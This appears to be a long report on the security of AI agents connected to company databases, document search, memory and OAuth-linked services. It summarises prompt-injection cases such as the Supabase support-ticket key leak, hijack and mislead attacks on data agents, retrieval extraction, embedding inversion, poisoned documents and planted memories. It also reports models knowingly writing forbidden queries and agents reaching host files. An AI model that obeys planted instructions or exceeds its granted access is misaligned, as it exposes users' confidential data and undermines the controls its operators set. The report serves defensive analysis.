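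One simple remedy is to write the access rules into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) tested this by adding plausible job roles and permissions to three existing collections of database questions. A model broke the rules if it used a forbidden column or answered a question it should have refused. GPT-5 did so in 2.6 per cent of requests on the easiest collection and 17.8 per cent on the hardest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.9 and 13.3 per cent. A small Snowflake model trained specially to write queries broke the rules in 49 to 82 per cent of requests.

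Violations became more common as questions drew on more tables. Some models reasoned correctly that a request was forbidden and then wrote the query anyway. Leaving the forbidden columns out of the schema lowered the violation rate for four open models but doubled it for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the model answered from the remaining columns instead of refusing. These tests did not include attacks on the models. Newer models may do better, but an access rule that fails even once in forty requests is unreliable. Fei and colleagues want the database to continue enforcing access rules.

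### Six data agents under attack

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. The tests were done in a laboratory on benchmark databases, although companies use both commercial services. The attacker was either an outsider whose data the company loads into its database or an employee typing prompts. Neither could change the model, the software, the access policies or the database system.

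The attacks fall into three classes. Hijack attacks make the agent break its rules. An attacker might plant a query or program code in a table cell, plant a false statement about what the user may access, or keep a session going until the agent stops applying a rule it enforced at the start. In mislead attacks, the attacker plants false material so that an honest user gets a wrong figure. Drain attacks make the agent waste tokens or computing time.

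Within these classes, the researchers defined 14 techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each, tailored to the tables and columns of the test databases. They did not revise any of the 350 attacks after seeing the results, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. A hijack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer. A mislead attack counted if the agent gave a figure within 10 per cent of the one the attacker wanted. A drain attack counted if it used more than five times the tokens or time of a comparable harmless request.

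The attack success rates below are averages over the techniques in each class, calculated from the published results. The averages for BigQuery cover only 11 techniques because its agent does not run Python.

| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 1% | 57% | 55% |
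| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database at all, so its low attack success figures are not evidence of strong defences. The Databricks result is more impressive, with one successful hijack in 150 attempts. The agent often cited a policy when it refused, but Databricks' ordinary permissions were also in force, so the test does not show how much of the protection came from the model.

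Attacks that exploited conflicts between sources succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent of attempts on the two commercial services. In one example, the agent reports an inflated revenue figure because it follows a planted file's instruction to multiply revenue by 1.5, rather than the column description's instruction to use it as stored. For BigQuery, the researchers supplied the planted documents as plain text, bypassing the service's step for extracting text from files, so its success rate applies only once the false material has reached the agent. The drain figures for the commercial services are harder to compare with the rest because the researchers could not see token counts there.

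The most serious hijacks reached the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. This happened in 3 to 9 per cent of hijack attempts on three of the open-source systems. Some attacks left scheduled tasks that kept running. DB-GPT runs its code in a closed container. Planted code ran there in 68 per cent of attempts, but no attack got out of the container.

Wang and colleagues replaced DB-GPT's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in turn. The overall attack success rate fell from 36 per cent to between 17 and 18 per cent, although no model stopped every attack, and planted queries worked about twice as often against Sonnet and GPT-5.2 as against DeepSeek. The researchers concluded that changing the model redistributes the risk instead of removing it, but the lower overall rate shows that a better model can still reduce it, even if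 it is not enough on its own. They tested no separate defences, but recommend keeping the policy in the prompt throughout a session, limiting resources, recording where each piece of evidence came from, and tracking what a session has disclosed in total.

### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides databases to website and app developers. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a customer of an app built on Supabase could use the developer's agent to read private tables. Willison (2025) describes the case in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

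The developer in the demonstration used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, connected to the app's database through Supabase's MCP server. One table held customers' messages to the support desk, and another held secret keys for connecting to other services. The database used row-level security, which limits each user to certain rows, but the agent connected under the service_role role, which is exempt from those limits.

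The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer later asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it read the ticket, followed the instructions, fetched the keys and added them to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read them, as any customer can read the replies to a ticket. The attack needed no outgoing mail, image or link, because the agent could write to a place the attacker could see. A single connection met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

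General Analysis demonstrated this leak on its own setup. Supabase states in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer has reported a leak through MCP. It also says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but acknowledges that the connection in this case had higher privileges. That is accurate, but the row-level security rules did not apply to the agent, so enforcing them did not protect the keys.

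Supabase's first changes were aimed at the model. In July 2025, one of its engineers listed them on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The documentation encouraged developers to use a read-only connection, the server wrapped every query result in a warning not to follow instructions inside it, and new tests checked that even weaker models did not follow such instructions. After these changes, the published attacks stopped working. The engineer still called the changes mitigations, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered the company's messages.

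By September Supabase had concluded that such guardrails were not enough, and its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. It acknowledged that many would ignore this because people who build apps with AI often work alone and develop directly on the production database. Its later documentation repeats the advice and offers a read-only mode and a limit to one project. Both settings are recommended but optional, and Supabase notes that without the project limit the server can reach every project in the organisation. The company had also planned access tokens with narrower rights, but in 2026 it still told developers who register a connection by hand to grant write access to everything, and said that finer choices would come later.

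Cursor normally asks the developer to approve each tool call, so an attentive developer could have stopped the attack. Supabase recommends keeping this setting on, but warns that people get tired of approving calls and that part of a request may be off screen.

### What the database can enforce

A database checks permissions in ordinary software, so nothing written in a ticket can override them. Suppose the pump manufacturer has five customers and two account managers, Ines and Marek. The firm adds a row-level rule that lets a user read a row only if it names that user as the account manager.

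| Customer | Account manager | Discount | Ines's agent receives it | Marek's agent receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | Ines | 12% | Yes | No |
| Brewery | Ines | 8% | Yes | No |
| Paper mill | Marek | 15% | No | Yes |
| Laundry | Marek | 5% | No | Yes |
| Shipyard | Nobody yet | 10% | No | No |

If the haulier's hidden passage leads Ines's agent to request every customer's discount, the agent gets two rows. If it asks for all discounts above 10 per cent, it gets only the dairy's. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, from the manual for the database system Supabase is built on, explains that the database checks the rule on each row before the conditions in the user's query, with a narrow exception for functions that cannot leak data. A row passes only if the rule is true for it, so neither agent gets the shipyard's row. If the firm turned row security on without writing a rule,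 ordinary users would get no rows.

All of this depends on the database receiving the identity of the person asking. With the shared service account from Ines's first request, queries for Ines and Marek would reach the database as the same user. If that account owned the table or could bypass row security, the rule would normally not apply, and both agents would receive all five rows.

The identity is usually passed on in one of two ways. The agent can query the database as the person who is asking. Databricks describes its Genie agents this way, and according to Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces*, the service checks the person's permissions each time they ask a question. Or the application can keep its own account and use a restricted view, a stored query that behaves like a table but shows only part of the data. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure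 views overview* recommends a version of this view for queries that a model has translated from ordinary language. The application supplies the user's identifier separately from the query, so according to Google Cloud, the agent cannot reach restricted data even if it tries. The identifier has to come from Ines's login, because if the model filled it in, a planted instruction could change it to Marek's.

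Views and column permissions can also hide particular fields. For example, the firm could hide the dairy's discount from Marek's agent but still let the agent see that the dairy exists, so that Marek can take a call when Ines is away.

A read-only account, which cannot add, change or delete records, would have stopped the Supabase attack at its last step, because the agent could not have written the keys into the ticket. The agent could still have read the keys, and if Cursor had another tool that could send data out, it could have leaked them that way. Willison considers the risk enormous even with read-only access, and Supabase also names prompt injection as its main concern in read-only mode.

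Query limits cap how long a query may run or how many rows it may return. One resource-draining attack on LAMBDA made the database combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows. LAMBDA had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A time limit of a few seconds would have ended the query. A limit on each query does not stop a long series of quick queries, so the whole session needs a limit too. A cap on rows has the same weakness, since an agent can fetch a large table in small portions.

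Logs let the firm find out afterwards what an agent read, though they don't prevent anything by themselves. They are much more useful when they identify the user behind each request, which is another reason to avoid a shared account. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, recommends logging, read-only execution, checks on each generated query, and human review in fields such as finance and healthcare.

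### What permissions leave open

The dairy and the brewery are both Ines's customers. A message from the dairy could get her agent to look up the brewery's discount and include it in the reply, using only queries that Ines is allowed to make. The database correctly returns the row but can't control where the agent sends it. Row-level permissions reduce the number of customers whose data could leak this way from five to two, but in the real firm, where Ines looks after forty customers, the data of all forty would still be exposed.

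Ines may also learn things from rows she cannot see. Suppose the firm lets all staff calculate average discounts across the company. The average for all five customers is 10 per cent. Without the paper mill, it is 8.75 per cent. Multiplying each average by the number of customers and subtracting gives Marek's customer away:

(5 × 10) − (4 × 8.75) = 15

The two queries reveal an individual discount only when combined. A person could already do this by hand, but a data agent can plan and run the whole series of queries in response to one broad request. Wang and colleagues got such reconstructions to work in 20 to 40 per cent of attempts on the open-source systems, compared with 4 per cent on Databricks and 12 per cent on BigQuery, which are commercial services.

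A common precaution is to refuse any statistic based on fewer than, say, three people or firms. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes FlowGuard, a prototype that makes the database enforce such rules by rewriting each query to include the check. In early tests, this added almost no time to most queries. It is a stronger protection than relying on the agent to follow the rule, but it would not protect the paper mill, because the two averages cover five and four customers, both above the minimum. To catch that, the database would have to compare each query with earlier ones from the same user and from colleagues who might pool their answers.

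Permissions also don't establish whether a record is true or safe for a model to read. Ines's agent is allowed to read the dairy's complaint, including any instructions hidden in it. FlowGuard can keep unchecked instructions out of the prompt by dropping every row that depends on text nobody has checked, but this would also drop the complaint Ines wants to answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent whose model writes the queries and the analysis program but never reads the results. Text planted in the database then can't influence the model, though the finished chart can still disclose private records. Because the model would never see the rows, it also couldn't notice that cancelled orders had distorted the count of late deliveries.

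## Document search and agent memory: permissions, leaks and planted entries

Much of a company's private data is in contracts, manuals, minutes and mail rather than database tables. An agent finds this text by searching for passages that resemble the question. A database can check permissions on every row, but a document search works on copies of the text, which may lack the original's permissions.

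### How the search works

Indexing software first splits each document into short passages called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One of OpenAI's current models produces 1,536 numbers per text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the same model turns it into an embedding, the search finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and the harness adds their text to the prompt.

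The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the two lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and Ines's question about what the firm promised the dairy on late deliveries became (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding in this example has length 1, so only the top line matters.

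| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity | May Ines read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery terms in the dairy's contract | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Plan to close the delivery desk | (1, 0) | 0.80 | No |
| Complaints procedure | (0, 1) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Canteen menu | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | Yes |

The sum for the contract is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. If the search returns the two closest chunks, Ines's assistant receives the contract terms and the secret plan, because the calculation doesn't include who is asking. A search that first excluded the chunks Ines isn't allowed to read would return the contract terms and the complaints procedure.

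Permissions can get lost at several points. The file store records who may open the plan, but the indexing software usually reads everything through its own account. A chunk keeps the file's access list only if someone built the software to copy it. The copied list can also go out of date. If the firm removes Ines from a folder on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she can search the folder for four more days. A shared service account causes the same problem here as in a database. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that users may retrieve documents they should not see even when the model itself is safe.

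### Files shared too widely

A search can also apply every permission correctly and still reveal too much. In a comic sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. The employee is fictional, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, the company behind the SalesBleed research, as saying he has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells products for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no figures.

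Copilot can only use files that its user may open, but this restriction helps little when the user's access is too broad. As John explains, many employees can open much more than their company meant to show them. Some sites are open to all staff, some links work for anyone, and old group memberships can go unchecked for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

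The permissions were already wrong before the assistant was introduced, but finding a badly protected file took time and some idea of where to look. Bargury argues that companies' permission systems depended on this effort to deter curious staff, whereas agents do not get tired or frustrated. Employees can now also come across such a file without looking for it, because an ordinary question can bring it up. Microsoft can fairly say that Copilot respects permissions, but switching it on can still immediately leave a company much more exposed.

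*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The survey did not measure how often such leaks happen.

### The confidential-email fault

Companies can also label material as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps labelled material out of certain uses. In early 2026 this safeguard failed in Copilot Chat without any attacker. The assistant summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite a policy that barred it from using them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January. It adds that inboxes were unaffected, though sent messages presumably included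 quoted incoming mail. Microsoft blamed a code error, acknowledged the fault publicly in February and said it had sent a corrected configuration to customers worldwide.

Microsoft said the Copilot fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This fits the known facts, because the users had written the emails themselves. A notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. The health service told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, according to a report carried by GMX.

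Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". That is harder to accept, because even if the policies stayed in place, they did not do what customers had set them up to do. A company may have good reasons to keep an email out of an assistant, even one that the email's author uses every day. A summary of the email can end up in another document without the original's label, and a prompt injection could expose anything in the prompt. No report shows that either happened here.

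### Copying a document store by asking questions

Some companies let people ask questions about a document collection that they would never release in full. Suppose the pump manufacturer sets up a support chatbot that draws on its repair notes. Any customer may get an answer based on the notes, but a competitor should not be able to use the chatbot to copy all of them.

In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called RAGCrawler that uses only ordinary-looking questions. The attacker has the same access as any user and a rough idea of the documents' subject, though the attack worked almost as well without the latter. The attacker's software maps the facts it has collected and asks questions to fill the gaps. The researchers built test systems from four collections of medical and scientific text, using 1,000 documents from each, and combined them with four models.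 After 1,000 questions, the attack had reached an average of 66.8 per cent of the documents, compared with 46.1 per cent for the best earlier method.

A document counted as "reached" if the system retrieved it to write a useful answer. The attacker saw only the answer, so much of the document's wording stayed private. Even so, a substitute chatbot built from the stolen answers could respond to between 38 and 53 per cent of test questions.

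A blunter kind of attack tells the model to repeat the retrieved passages. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) produced new queries by altering text already obtained, so the attacker needs no language model of their own. They attacked five laboratory systems that each held 1,000 documents, all running small open models. With 1,000 or 2,000 queries, they recovered between 68.5 and 96.9 per cent of the documents, and the first half took between 208 and 997 queries. A document counted as recovered if the copy scored above 0.5 on a measure of shared wording, so some copies were incomplete. By the same standard, RAGCrawler recovered at most 1 per cent.

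Common safeguards gave only limited protection. Coşğun and colleagues added Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts and answers for unsafe content. It blocked 41 per cent of the queries to one system, but the attack still recovered half of that system's documents. Across all five systems, the attack recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's built-in guardrails completely stopped an older attack that demanded the text outright, but RAGCrawler still reached 46 to 80 per cent of the documents behind that model. Yao and colleagues had the system rewrite each question before searching, partly to remove hostile wording. This raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69 to 74 per cent because the clearer questions retrieved more relevant documents.

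Both attacks were tested on small collections, which makes them look more effective than they would be on large ones. Each of Yao's questions retrieved ten documents by default, so 1,000 questions could retrieve 10,000 documents, counting repeats, from a store of only 1,000. In a store of a million documents, the same number of questions could reach at most 1 per cent. A limit on questions per user therefore protects a large store quite well but a small one poorly. It would inconvenience few customers, since few need to ask a support chatbot hundreds of questions. In an internal assistant that checks permissions, an employee using either attack would get only material they could already open, though faster.

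### Turning embeddings back into text

Anyone who obtains the embeddings may not need the chatbot, because text can be recovered from its embedding. Some companies store embeddings without the original text, wrongly assuming that nobody can read anything from them. A 2023 method called vec2text uses one model to generate a guess at the text from its embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one, corrects the guess, then repeats the comparison and correction. In its best setting, the method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

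*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applies vec2text to newer commercial models. It assumes an attacker who has stolen some embeddings, knows which model made them and can use that model to produce training examples. Training the attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The researchers tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories from their embeddings. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long. They recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related requests and 24.5 per cent of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalisation and leading or trailing spaces. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6 and 18.5 per cent.

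These texts were about one sentence long, whereas a chunk of a contract is much longer and probably harder to recover word for word. Many of the health requests may also have followed stock patterns that are easy to guess. But an attacker may need only a name or a price, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often imperfect copies still contained them.

Other researchers have reduced what the attacker needs. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), *Zero2Text* (2026) requires only the ability to query the embedding model, with no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did not need access to that model or need to know which one it was. Different models arrange meanings in similar patterns, so software can learn to translate a large set of embeddings from an unknown model into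 those of a familiar one. The researchers trained it on a million embeddings from each model. In tests on text similar to the training data, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. With patient records, the rate fell to 1 per cent for one pair of models. Jha and colleagues conclude that a stolen collection of embeddings can reveal sensitive facts about the original documents, such as the topic of an email.

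A company should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. Disguising them is difficult. One proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number, but this changes only the embedding's length, which cosine similarity ignores. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses the proposal because an attacker can rescale each embedding to length 1. Adding random noise changes the direction too, but enough noise to hide the text can also make the search less accurate.

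### Planted documents

An attacker who can add text to a store can change what the assistant tells other people. The planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) did both in laboratory tests. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time on a standard set of questions. The store held millions of texts, but its size offered little protection because only the few passages closest to the question enter the prompt.

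PoisonedRAG assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance. Real attackers rarely know the exact wording, though they can often guess the subject. Later attacks do not need the question. For example, Topic-FlipRAG shifts the stance of answers on a whole topic without knowing what users will ask. Its results use a different measure, so they cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's 97 per cent.

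The evidence on realistic conditions is still thin. Of the 15 evaluation studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only one focused on attacks whose targets are not fixed in advance, and it concerned extraction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) also finds few plain measurements of how corrupted text affects the modest systems that many practitioners run. The tests by Wang and colleagues come closer to realistic conditions, since planted material misled two commercial data agents even when genuine sources contradicted it. EchoLeak and ReLeak show that an outsider can get text into the search results of a widely used product just by sending an email. Those emails contained instructions, however, and a false statement may be harder to detect because it doesn't tell the model to do anything.

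Many defences look for passages that seem odd, but Xu and colleagues warn that newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection. *RobustRAG* processes the passages separately and combines the results, so that a few bad passages cannot control the answer. Under a limited attack, it could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but only 31 to 38 per cent of those without choices. The guarantee also requires genuine evidence to outweigh planted evidence, which may not be possible if the pump manufacturer has only one genuine document about a particular valve.

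### Planted memories

An agent's memory is in one respect easier for an attacker to reach than a document store, because the agent writes the entries itself. An attacker without write permission can add an entry if text in a message causes the agent to save one.

Suppose the haulier's message contains a hidden instruction to remember that delivery complaints should always be copied to an outside address. Ines asks for a summary of the message, and the assistant saves the note. She finishes the conversation and deletes the message. Three weeks later, she asks for help with a complaint from the brewery. The harness puts the saved notes into the new prompt, including the genuine one about short replies, and the assistant suggests copying in the outside address. If the harness recorded only the note's text, nothing in the prompt shows that a stranger wrote it.

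Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant already behaved this way in 2023, and CoSnitch planted notes in the consumer version of Copilot. Xu and colleagues list three more attacks (*AgentPoison*, *MINJA* and *MemoryGraft*) that plant records to influence an agent's later searches, plans or actions. If several employees share a memory, a note planted through Ines's mail can also affect Marek's assistant, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call cross-user contamination.

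Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that removing the email does not remove a memory it has already created. A clean model can still behave as if someone had tampered with it, because the harmful instruction is in the notes, not in the model's weights. Restoring the system from a backup may bring the instruction back. Matsuoka also considers a much larger attack, in which many agents carry a dormant instruction to destroy data and a later message activates it. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, often with high success rates, but he found no public record of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

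### Remedies and their costs

The basic remedy for a search that ignores permissions is to check them each time someone asks. If the software picks the ten closest chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, Ines may be left with two, or none, even though other useful chunks were available. If it excludes forbidden chunks first, she gets the ten closest chunks she is allowed to read, but the index has to hold an up-to-date access list for every chunk. As with row-level permissions in a database, the check needs the identity of the person asking. The check doesn't fix oversharing. A company can do that only by reviewing who has access to what, which is slow and needs people who know the files.

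A firm can also keep separate indexes, such as one for personnel files that only the personnel department's assistant can search. A mistake in a file's access list then exposes it to fewer people. But the firm has to duplicate documents that several departments use, and a question that spans two indexes may get an incomplete answer. Giving each user a separate memory similarly keeps a note planted through Ines from reaching Marek, but his assistant also misses anything useful that hers has learned.

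Neither measure helps against a hostile email that Ines is allowed to read. For that, the system needs to record the provenance of each chunk or note, meaning who wrote it and how it arrived, so that the search can leave out sources the firm does not trust. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a preview of such a setting, which stops Copilot from basing answers on external or untrusted mail. It is off by default, and turning it on would also exclude the dairy's complaint. Provenance also cannot establish that a statement is true, because a trusted customer can be wrong or have a hijacked mailbox.

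In Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 of 64 attack studies begin by planting material in the store, but only 4 of 56 defence studies focus on checking what goes in, tracing it or repairing the store afterwards.

For memory, the harness can show Ines each proposed note and its source before saving it. She would probably reject an instruction to copy complaints to a stranger if she read it. But frequent requests would interrupt her work, and she would get used to approving them without looking, which is the problem Supabase described with tool calls. A stricter rule would be to save nothing from a conversation in which the agent had read outside text. This would block the haulier's note, but it would also prevent the agent from saving a customer's new telephone number.

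Fully deleting a document is difficult because its content also remains in chunks, embeddings, backups and notes that an agent has made from it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the deleted entries, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. Many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted because removing it would disrupt the links that make searches fast. To get these embeddings, an attacker would need to read the raw files, for instance from a stolen backup.

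The researchers recovered 25.5 per cent of the people's names and 46.4 per cent of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. Some of these may have been lucky guesses or details shared with other entries. In a stricter check of 50 records whose details appeared nowhere in the remaining data, they recovered a detail from nine. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of medical shorthand.

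Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 entries and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. Destroying the key is harder. An ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, left key data recoverable from the disk, so the researchers recommend keeping keys in protected hardware or overwriting them before deletion. An older backup with unencrypted embeddings would still be readable, so the firm would have to find and erase it separately.

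## Stolen access tokens: the Drift and Klue breaches

An attacker with a valid access token for a company's customer records can read them without deceiving an assistant. Suppliers of connected applications hold such tokens for all their customers. In August 2025 and June 2026, intruders broke into such a supplier and used its tokens to copy its customers' data. Unlike the Copilot flaws, both were real intrusions with named victims.

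### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth is a standard that lets users give one application access to data held by another. Suppose Ines's firm keeps its customer records in Salesforce and puts an AI chat assistant on its website. The assistant has to look up existing customers and save the details of new ones, so the sales manager connects it to Salesforce.

The chat product sends the manager's browser to Salesforce's login page with a list of the permissions it requests, called scopes. The scopes might cover only contacts, or everything the manager can do. She logs in with her password and a code from her phone, reads the list and approves it. Salesforce then gives the chat product an access token to include with each request for data.

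Access tokens usually expire quickly, but the assistant has to keep working at night, when nobody is there to log in again. Salesforce therefore also issues a refresh token, which the product exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

| | Who holds it | How long it usually works | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The manager | Until she changes it | Try to log in, but still face the phone code |
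| Access token | The chat product | Minutes or hours | Read whatever the scopes allow |
| Refresh token | The chat product | Often until someone revokes it | Get new access tokens, in many setups only with the product's own secret as well |

The password and phone code protect only the moment when the manager approves the connection. After that, Salesforce checks the token, and an ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. A thief who uses one never logs in as the manager, so warnings about strange logins are little help. Microsoft (2026) found that thefts of this kind often looked exactly like normal activity by an approved application.

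### Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. Its AI chat product, Drift, talks to visitors on customers' websites. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

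*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to count the records in customers' Salesforce accounts and export large amounts of data. The data included customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. The intruder then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's investigators concluded that these credentials were the main target. People paste passwords into support tickets, so the theft could lead to break-ins at systems that had never been connected to Drift. The intruder deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

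Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token held by Drift as possibly stolen. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one email account was exposed. Customers who had connected Drift to other software with keys they managed had to cancel those keys themselves, because Salesloft could not.

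Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, some of which may have lost nothing. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025), but that count leaves out any that had not disclosed it. Cyber Daily names Cloudflare and Zscaler, two large security and networking companies, among the victims. How the intruder first got into the GitHub account was still unknown at that point.

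### Klue, June 2026

Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and turns it into short guides for salespeople. Martin's *OAuth Hacks Return* describes it as an AI platform with about 500 customers.

The security company CrowdStrike investigated the breach for Klue and finished on 30 June. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' software. The code collected access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and warned Klue on 12 June. Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced the OAuth credentials that morning. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder got the GitHub token.

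Huntress (2026), a security company that was also a Klue customer, adds that Klue had created the credential to test a connection to another product and never disabled it after abandoning the idea.

The thieves worked fast. *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) describes scripts that copied Salesforce records for almost 24 hours, and a burst of nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (Villatoro, 2026) reports that all of the intruder's activity at the software company Jamf took place on 11 June, before anyone had warned Klue.

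Klue temporarily disabled its connections to nine services, including Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and Zoom, but this does not mean that data was stolen from all of them. Affected companies reported losing data from Salesforce and from Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) says the company found no direct impact on recordings or transcripts, and Huntress found that the intruder had reached only information about Huntress employees in Gong. The intruder took business contacts, price quotes and salespeople's notes from Huntress's Salesforce account, but no passwords or payment card data.

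Several of the victims are security companies. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, lists Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf, Tanium and ReliaQuest. Listing ReliaQuest is a mistake, as McCabe and Feminella, who work there, report that the company does not use Klue and was not affected. According to HackerOne's *Security Advisory*, someone also copied HackerOne's customer data through the same connection.

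On 16 June, staff at Huntress received emails giving them 48 hours to make contact. A new extortion group called Icarus published data from Huntress and several other companies on 22 June. Two days later, a separate party claimed to have the stolen data and named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress had not verified the claim.

Klue alerted its customers on 13 June but made no public statement until 19 June, after several security companies had published their own reports. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) covers the statement, in which Klue's chief executive, Jason Smith, said the intruder did not appear to have touched content stored in Klue itself. He pointed out that one break-in can now affect many connected companies, but accepted that this did not reduce Klue's responsibility.

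### Are these AI risks?

Both breaches can reasonably be called ordinary thefts from a supplier, because nobody had to deceive a model. The SalesBleed attack on Salesforce's own agents needed an agent to follow planted text, whereas the Drift intruder only had to present a token. Drift's chat assistant was involved only as the reason Salesloft held the tokens, although the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". A website chat tool with no language model would have needed much the same connection to save a visitor's details. Microsoft also describes thefts that required no AI product, in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a fake copy of a Salesforce data tool.

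The other view is that AI products multiply the applications that hold broad, lasting access. An assistant is more useful the more it can read, and it often has to work while its user is away, so its maker has reason to request wide scopes and refresh tokens. Klue, with its nine connected services, fits this description better than Drift. But software for tracking competitors would use sales notes and call records with or without a model. One breached supplier also can't show that such suppliers are becoming more common. None of the investigations counted the applications companies connect and compared the access AI products request with what other software requests, which would be needed to show this.

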